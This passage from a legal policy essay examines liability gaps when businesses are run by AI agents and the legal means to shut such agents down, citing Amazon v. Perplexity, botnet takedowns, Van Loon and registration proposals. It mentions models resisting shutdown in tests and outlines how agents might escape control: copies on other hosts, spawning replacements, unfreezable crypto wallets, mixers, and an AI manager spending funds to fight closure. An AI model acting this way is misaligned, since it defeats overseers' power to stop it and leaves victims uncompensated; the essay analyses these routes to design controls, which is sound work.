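If they are right, courts could have one less reason to pierce the corporate veil of a company run by AI agents and hold its owner liable. The owner of a small company may pay personal bills from its account or forget to keep minutes, and courts can treat this as a sign that the company was never really separate from its owner. Software can keep separate accounts and write minutes for thousands of companies at almost no cost. Courts would then have to give more weight to whether a company had enough money for the risks it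 took.

### Buying a company without showing identification

A victim can pierce the veil only if somebody knows who owns the company. Shell companies, which have no real business of their own, make owners hard to identify when the sellers of these companies do not check who is buying. International rules against money laundering require that authorities be able to find a company's real owner, and in practice this depends on the firms that set up companies for clients.

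In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms checked their customers' identity. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, requesting a company and asking what identification they would need to show. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any. In the main international sample, a customer would have had to approach about twelve firms, on average, before one offered an untraceable company.

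Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. In the separate American sample, 41.5 percent of the firms that replied required no identity documents, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms asked for notarised ones. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply. When the fictitious customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, fewer firms asked for certified documents.

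The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers to provide a company without requiring identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of all approaches, while full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so this is weak evidence of a decline in compliance. But the results give no sign that a decade of stricter rules had made untraceable companies harder to buy.

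Naming a human does not always help much either. In 2009, the authorities in Bangkok found North Korean weapons on a plane that a New Zealand shell company had leased. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, recounts that a court convicted the company's director, Lu Zhang, of 74 counts of giving a false address, then discharged her because she knew nothing about the other crimes. A register of AI entities could fill up with directors and owners like her if it accepted any real person's name.

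These tests measured how easily a customer could get an untraceable company, not how often customers misuse one. The researchers say that most shell companies serve lawful purposes. AI agents are likely to make untraceable companies easier to get, since an agent could write to all 3,773 firms in an afternoon and pick the one that asked the fewest questions.

### Many small entities and one shared model

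Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank applies the theory of limited liability to AI entities in a paper whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Because such entities would cost almost nothing to create, an owner could split one business among a great many of them.

Suppose Norwood runs twenty agents in one company that holds $1,000,000. Each agent poses the same risk as before, and a victim of any of them can claim the whole sum, so the precaution is worth its $4,000 cost for each agent. Norwood then divides the business into twenty companies with one agent and $50,000 each. The total capital is the same, but each precaution now saves Norwood only $250 in expected liability. If Norwood drops all twenty precautions, expected harm doubles from $100,000 to $200,000 a year, of which victims can expect to recover only about $10,000.

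A law requiring every entity to hold $50,000 would not prevent this. Zucca adds that even entities covering a few units of activity keep most of their protection from liability. If each of five companies had four agents and $200,000, the precaution would still save only $1,000.

Human businesses have done the same. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued William Carlton, whose fleet was split among ten companies with two cabs each. Each cab carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that splitting the fleet and carrying so little insurance was not by itself enough to make Carlton personally liable. Having to keep separate accounts for each company limits how many a human owner will set up, but an AI agent could keep accounts for ten thousand.

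Zucca also argues that many entities would run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail together. Suppose a thousand companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing $1 million of harm. If the failures are independent, about ten happen each year, causing about $10 million of harm, and a shared fund of $20 million would cover the claims in almost every year. If the only risk is a common defect with a 1 percent chance a year of making all thousand fail at once, the average yearly harm is still $10 million, but it comes as a single $1 billion loss, and the fund can pay only 2 percent of it.

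The developer is best placed to prevent a shared failure, but under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which lenders sell their loans to investors. A lender that keeps none of the risk has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay, so regulators require it to keep at least 5 percent. With AI entities, the victims bear most of the risk, and unlike investors, they never agreed to take it or set a price for it.

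Making the developer cover 5 percent of the unpaid loss would give it little reason to test in this case. Suppose it could halve the chance of the shared failure by spending $2 million a year on testing, avoiding $5 million of expected harm a year. The thousand companies hold $50,000 each, or $50 million in total, which would leave $950 million unpaid. Testing would save the developer only $237,500 a year if it had to cover 5 percent of that gap, compared with $4.75 million if it had to cover all of it. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work.

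A developer would also need money to pay such claims, and the usual capital rules may not require it to have enough. Insurance regulation often requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. If the shared failure had a 0.4 percent chance each year, a company could meet that standard without holding any capital for it. Reducing the chance to 0.1 percent would avoid $3 million of expected harm a year but would not lower the capital requirement.

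The Institute for Family Studies (2026) warns that AI personhood would insulate AI companies from liability, and Zucca explains how this could happen even if every entity obeyed the law. The severity of the problem depends on how often deployers of the same model experience the same failures. Deployers give the model different tools and instructions, so many defects would affect only some deployers.

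### How AI agents differ from polluters

In *The Death of Liability*, Lynn LoPucki compared the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without risking their own chips, and predicted that more and more businesses would arrange to have nothing that victims could take. Critics replied with data on companies' assets, debts and insurance, which suggested that most businesses had not done this and had good reasons not to.

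One such reason is that an ordinary business needs assets to operate. A chemical company owns plants, which a court can sell. An AI agent needs a model and computing power, and its owner can rent both by the hour. A company that runs agents could therefore do a lot of business while owning almost nothing, so the critics' reassurance applies less well to it than to a chemical company.

Other differences make AI agents easier to control. A defamatory post or a fraudulent order usually does its damage within weeks, so owners have less time to close the company before anyone notices. Many precautions are also much cheaper than rebuilding a factory's equipment. A developer can require approval for public posts by default, and most deployers may never change the setting.

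It is also unclear how closely AI managers would behave like human ones. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from firms whose executives' pay rewarded risk-taking, but an AI agent has no share options. Its training might make it more cautious than a human manager, or it might follow an instruction to minimise costs more literally than a human would.

### Capital, insurance, and liability for owners and developers

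The proposed remedies would affect the $4,000 precaution differently, and owners could try to avoid each of them in a different way.

| Remedy | Would the precaution pay? | How someone might avoid the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital of $100,000 per entity | No, it would save the owner only $500 a year | Put fewer agents in each entity |
| Compulsory insurance for $1,000,000 | Yes, if the premium falls by more than $4,000 when the owner takes the precaution | Let the policy lapse, or lie to the insurer |
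| Unlimited liability for whoever controls the entity | Yes, if that person or company has more than $800,000 | Hide who is in control, or hire an independent contractor |
| Developer liability | The developer may build the precaution into its product | Use a model whose developer no court can reach |
| Disclosure of owners alone | No, because the owner's liability is still limited | Register a false name or a front person |

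A minimum capital rule is simple to check, but a minimum high enough to work is expensive. If Norwood had to keep $800,000 in a safe account that earned three percentage points less than its own business, it would give up $24,000 a year for the sake of a $4,000 precaution. Delaware's draft has an advantage over a fixed minimum because its capital test depends on what the company does. Among American insurance companies, however, minimum capital rules reduced insolvencies only by keeping small, risky firms out of the market, and the firms that did enter failed as often as before.

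Insurance costs less because one insurer's capital can back many companies. A fair premium for the agent in the example would be about $10,000 a year without the precaution and $5,000 with it, so Norwood would save $1,000 after paying for the precaution. But if the insurer could not tell whether Norwood took the precaution, it would charge the same premium either way. Victims would still receive compensation, but Norwood would have no reason to take more care. This problem may be smaller for AI agents than for people, because an insurer could require access to the agents' logs and settings. However, an insurer that covered a thousand companies using the same model could face all their claims at once if the model failed.

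Making owners pay is the most direct solution when a company like Norwood owns the entity. Hansmann and Kraakman would go further and remove limited liability for torts even in companies with many shareholders. Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to their holding, so someone with 1 percent of a company that left $10 million unpaid would owe $100,000. Investors would not have to worry about how rich the other shareholders were.

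LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability* (2026), objects that enforcing this could take thousands of lawsuits, and that shares could end up with investors in places where American judgments are hard to enforce. LoPucki would instead make whoever controls a company liable for its torts, usually in a single lawsuit. Owners around the world would have to consent to the jurisdiction of American courts, and anyone who did not pay such a judgment could not do business in the United States.

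Controller liability would also deal with splitting, since Norwood controls all twenty of its companies. But LoPucki bases liability on actual control, not on the ability to control. The owner of an A-corp who left every decision to its agents could argue that nobody was in control, or that the agents were. A statute for AI entities should therefore treat anyone who can replace or shut down the managing agent as its controller. Zucca's proposal to combine the liability of all entities under common control would need a similar definition.

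Owner liability does not help when the owner is poor, and it does little about defects that deployers cannot detect. Developer liability is more useful in these cases, but it could make developers pay for harm that deployers caused by giving an agent reckless instructions. Zucca limits developer liability to defects in the model, so courts would still have to decide whether a failure came from the model or from how it was used. Open-weight models are harder, because their developers may earn nothing from a deployer and have no influence over what it does. Compulsory insurance for the deployer is probably better for these models.

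Disclosing a company's owners supports all of these remedies, provided somebody verifies the information. Britain requires companies to name their real owners in a public register, but one of the owners listed was a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Findley, Gullo and colleagues report that companies did not have to provide proof of the names they registered.

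## Who can shut down an agent, and by what legal power

Liability and insurance help victims after the harm, but an agent can go on causing harm until somebody stops it. Suppose Calder has traced the false post about its valves to Norwood, but the sub-agents are still running, and one of them repeats the statement on another website every few days. Calder wants the posts to stop without having to wait for a trial.

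### What shutting down an agent can mean

An agent needs a computer to run on, a model, credentials for the services it uses and usually some money. Different companies control these, so "shutting down" an agent can mean several things.

| Action | Who can take it | What could compel them | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the running process | The deployer, the host or anyone else who controls the computer | A court order; a seizure warrant in a criminal case | Copies on other computers |
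| Revoke credentials | The principal, or the service that issued them | A court order | The agent itself, using other accounts |
| Freeze accounts | A bank or payment company | A court order; government sanctions | Work that needs no bank |
| Withdraw the model or hosting | The developer or the host | A court order; in the EU, a European Commission order to withdraw a general-purpose model | Agents on downloaded models or with another host |
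| Dissolve the company behind the agent | Its owners, a court or sometimes a state official | Company law | The software |

Most shutdowns don't need a court, because hosts and developers usually have contracts that let them suspend customers who break their rules. Calder's quickest option is therefore probably to complain to the sub-agents' host. But a host that acted on every complaint would give companies an easy way to shut down competitors' agents, so it has good reason to ask for evidence first.

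Legal power matters when the company that could stop the agent refuses. Courts enforce their orders by fining or jailing people who disobey, which doesn't work on software. Calder would therefore seek an injunction against Norwood, a court order to do or stop doing something. In American federal courts, an injunction also binds the defendant's employees and anyone who knows of the order and helps the defendant disobey it. It does not automatically bind a host that has only rented Norwood a server.

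A defendant who cannot comply has a defence, so an order to "stop all your agents" may achieve little if Norwood has lost track of them. Calder would do better to ask for specific steps, such as revoking every token that Norwood has issued and naming every host it pays. Calder should also ask Norwood to save a copy of each agent before stopping it, because the best evidence may otherwise be lost, as it probably was in the matplotlib case.

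The false post raises another problem because American courts rarely ban a statement before finding it defamatory. Even after such a finding, the website may not have to remove the post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court threw out an order requiring Yelp to remove reviews that a lower court had found defamatory.

Freezing Norwood's bank account would also be hard. The US Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999) that federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's money just to secure damages a claimant might later win. State laws allow some exceptions. Dissolving Norwood would take even longer, and its agents could keep running until somebody stopped paying for them.

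Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a control that the agent cannot reach is safer than telling it to stop.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity are in dispute over who must stop a shopping agent that a website does not want. The assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can shop for its user. It sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assistant needs both the user's direction and those instructions to work. Each user can therefore stop their own assistant, and Perplexity can stop all of them, but Amazon can only try to block them from its site.

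Amazon's complaint alleges that it first put up a technical barrier to block Perplexity's AI agents, on 19 August 2025, and that Perplexity evaded it within 24 hours with a software update, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In October, Amazon's lawyer wrote to Perplexity's chief executive demanding that the company stop "using, enabling, or deploying" the agents on Amazon's sites (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November.

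The injunction Amazon won on 9 March 2026 was likewise addressed to the company, Perplexity. Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). But the appeals court paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)) and set it aside on 4 August.

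The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so someone else had to be accessing Amazon's computers. They decided it was the user, because the user's browser contacted Amazon, not Perplexity's servers. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI assistant.

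That worry is reasonable, but the result makes it harder to stop an agent. The hacking law does not apply to Perplexity on these facts, although Perplexity could stop every assistant at once. It might apply to the users, but Amazon would have to sue its own customers one at a time, and each lawsuit would stop one assistant. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, says the ruling also gives developers a strong incentive to run agents through users' own browsers and devices. If the model ran on the user's device too, the developer might have no way to stop the agent.

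The judges limited their ruling to "access" under the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including in tort. They noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes a promising precedent for Amazon. LinkedIn could not use the same hacking law to stop a company called hiQ from collecting its public data, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with an agreed judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. To get a similar result, Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity had accepted Amazon's terms itself or had wrongly led its users to break them.

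On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case then returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). That accusation could matter a lot because the August ruling depended on how Perplexity's system worked.

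Amazon had also begun to block Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, but Amazon could evidently recognise it well enough to block it. Amazon can impose such a block immediately and without a court order. But the block protects only Amazon, and it may last only until the developer gets around it, as Perplexity allegedly did within a day.

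### When the principal is dead, dissolved, abroad or unknown

Amazon knew which company to sue. Suppose instead that Norwood's agents belong to a sole trader who dies, and that three copies keep running with different hosts. The agents are property, so they pass to the trader's estate, and the executor can stop them. But the executor may not know about the agents or may lack the passwords. If nobody takes charge of the estate, a creditor such as Calder can often ask a court to appoint an administrator. That can take months, although the agents may stop sooner if the trader's bank closes the account that pays for their servers.

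Similarly, when a company has dissolved, American courts can often appoint a receiver to take control of what it left behind, including its hosting accounts.

If the principal is abroad, an American court may have no power over it. Foreign courts also enforce orders to pay money more readily than orders to do something. Calder would therefore probably have more success against an American host or payment company, if the agent uses one. If the agent's principal, host and bank are all abroad, Calder may have no affordable way to shut it down through the courts.

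The best precedent for shutting down an agent whose principal is unknown comes from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In 2010, Microsoft sued 27 unidentified people who ran a botnet called Waledac. Before the defendants learned of the lawsuit, a federal court in Virginia ordered the company that manages .com addresses to cut off 277 that the operators used to control the network. The next year, another federal court let the FBI take over the servers behind the Coreflood botnet and send the infected computers a command to stop.

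These cases are encouraging because the courts acted without knowing who was responsible. But both botnets depended on central servers. An agent that calls a hosted model has a similar weakness, since the model's developer can cut off every copy that uses the same account. If an agent runs on a downloaded model, someone would have to find each copy and persuade or compel its host to shut it down.

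An agent's copies also need to be stopped at the same time. If Calder gets two hosts to stop their copies on Monday and the third acts on Friday, the third copy has four days to start replacements elsewhere. To prevent this, a court would have to order all the hosts to act at once and keep the order secret until then. That is feasible for three hosts in one country but much harder for thirty hosts in ten countries.

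### Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury

Even an agent with an unknown principal runs on a computer that belongs to somebody. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a court dealt with software that had no owner. The case was about Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users put coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers gave up their power to change the programs that run the pools. Willett (2024) explains that nobody could alter, remove or control those programs afterward.

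The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The Treasury relied on a law that lets the government block "property" in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. Six users of the service challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to block the service's unalterable programs. The court found that the programs were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024).

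The lower court had compared the programs to a vending machine, but the appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025). The Treasury did not appeal, and it lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A month later, a judge permanently barred it from enforcing them (Keely, *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2025).

Governments could still pursue the developers. American prosecutors had charged two of them, and the Dutch authorities had arrested a third. But convicting them could not stop the pools, because the developers no longer controlled them.

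AI agents can still be stopped after *Van Loon*, because running a capable model takes far more computing power than a blockchain provides, so the model has to run on machines that somebody owns and can switch off. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* also says the court's reasoning would not seem to apply where a group keeps some control over its software. The ruling matters more for an agent's money, since an agent could keep its savings in an unalterable program that nobody can freeze, although a host could still refuse to be paid from those savings.

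The sanctions on Tornado Cash forbade Americans to deal with it, but they could never have switched it off. They failed in court because the statute applied only to property that belonged to someone. Legislators could avoid this requirement in new laws by prohibiting people from dealing with certain software, whether or not anyone owns it.

### Revoking an agent's registration

Under Hadfield's proposal to register AI agents, anyone who deals with an agent would have to check that its registration is valid, so officials could cut the agent off from trade by revoking the registration. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". It would apply to agents that had broken the law and to agents whose training did not meet required standards. States discipline doctors and stockbrokers in a similar way, by withdrawing their licences.

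The main advantage of revocation in the hard cases above is that it does not require the principal's cooperation. If the sole trader has died and nobody can find the three copies, an official could still revoke the copies' registration, and every supplier that checked the register would refuse their orders.

Cancelling an agent's registration stops it only if suppliers keep checking. If Calder checks an agent only when the agent opens an account, and the agent loses its registration a week later, Calder will keep filling its orders. Hadfield also proposes a separate register of advanced models, and suggests that software might check a model's registration each time a customer uses it. The same approach would suit agents. But suspending a popular model would stop thousands of businesses at once, including many that had done nothing wrong, so officials might hesitate to do it even when the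 danger was serious.

Revocation also would not stop a sub-agent from repeating the false post, unless the duty to check extended to websites.

How many suppliers would have to comply? An agent needs only one seller of computing power that ignores the register. If a share *u* of sellers ignore it, and the agent approaches *n* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *u*)^*n*

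If one seller in a hundred ignores the register, an agent that approaches 200 sellers has an 87 percent chance of finding one that does. If only one in a thousand ignores it, the chance falls to 18 percent. An agent could send 200 emails in a few minutes, so revocation will not reliably stop it from making one essential purchase unless almost every seller checks the register.

Revocation could force a self-supporting agent to shut down even if it cuts off only part of the agent's income. Suppose an agent without a living principal earns $900 a month and pays $600 for its server. If revocation halves its income, it loses $150 a month and will eventually have to stop. But an agent with $18,000 in savings could cover that loss for ten years, and a human who wanted the agent to continue could cover it indefinitely.

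### Limits on payments

How well revocation works therefore depends heavily on an agent's savings. Hadfield and colleagues worry that a malicious person could tell agents to accumulate as much money as possible, or that agents might do so on their own, faster than regulators could respond. They point out that the new payment protocols for agents mostly standardise how agents pay, which does not address this problem.

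One option is to limit agents' access to the payment system. Agents would have to pass compliance checks before making transactions, and rules could restrict which kinds they make. Banks would also have agreed procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents, meaning those acting outside anyone's control. An agent might have to show identification before opening a bank account or renting AI chips, but not for less consequential purchases.

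Concentrating on banks and large chip-rental companies makes sense because there are far fewer of them than shops. Officials could inspect them more easily and bring the share that ignores the rules close to zero. Small shops could then have lighter duties, since an agent that can't hold money or rent a computer would struggle to do much harm.

Cryptocurrency is the main way around these limits. If only the agent knows the key to its wallet, no bank or person could comply with an order to hand over the money. A mixer such as Tornado Cash would also let the agent move funds from an address officials were watching to a new one. Hadfield and colleagues consider extending identity checks across the whole economy, but expect this to be burdensome and hard to apply uniformly.

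Still, an agent usually has to spend its cryptocurrency somewhere. Courts can give orders to the companies that exchange it for dollars, and the companies that issue some dollar-backed coins can freeze coins at a particular address. The hardest case is an agent that earns cryptocurrency from people who do not check registration and pays it to a host that does not check either. Registration and payment rules would not stop such an agent, so officials would have to find the host and perhaps rely on a foreign government to act against the host.

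### Whether a legal entity would be easier to shut down

Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company run by AI agents. An A-corp would give Calder a known target with assets to seize. A court could also appoint a receiver to take over the secret key that controls the company's money and contracts. The receiver could then revoke the authority of all sub-agents at once, without finding them first.

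Governments could also make legal status depend on whether the software can be stopped. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* discusses legislation on decentralised organisations that requires their programs to be "capable of upgrade or amendment". A group that meets this condition keeps control of its software, which may bring the software back within the government's power to impose sanctions. Delaware's draft would similarly require applicants to swear that they can terminate the AI agent.

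The main argument against legal status is that an entity that can be sued can also defend itself. American companies have a constitutional right to due process before the government takes their property, and an A-corp would probably have it too. It could hire lawyers, ask for a stay and appeal, but an agent's owner can already do all of this. For example, Perplexity's assistant has no legal status, but Perplexity got the injunction against the company paused within about a week and never had to comply.

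The more important difference is who decides whether to keep fighting the lawsuit. A human owner will usually give up when it costs more than the agent is worth. An AI manager whose goals depend on the company's survival might spend everything the company has. If an A-corp with $500,000 spent $300,000 resisting closure, only $200,000 would remain to pay Calder's $400,000 judgment.

Legislators could reduce this risk by letting a court put a human receiver in charge once there is strong evidence of serious harm. The receiver would decide whether an appeal was worth the money, and the agents would remain suspended in the meantime. This would sometimes shut down a harmless business for months, so the court should be able to order a claimant who was wrong to compensate the business.

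With that safeguard, an A-corp would probably be easier to stop than an agent whose principal nobody can find, but it would not be much easier to stop than one owned by an ordinary company with a known address, because a court can already order that company to act. A receiver would have no control over copies that had left the A-corp and no longer used its key. To stop those, someone would still have to find the computers running them.
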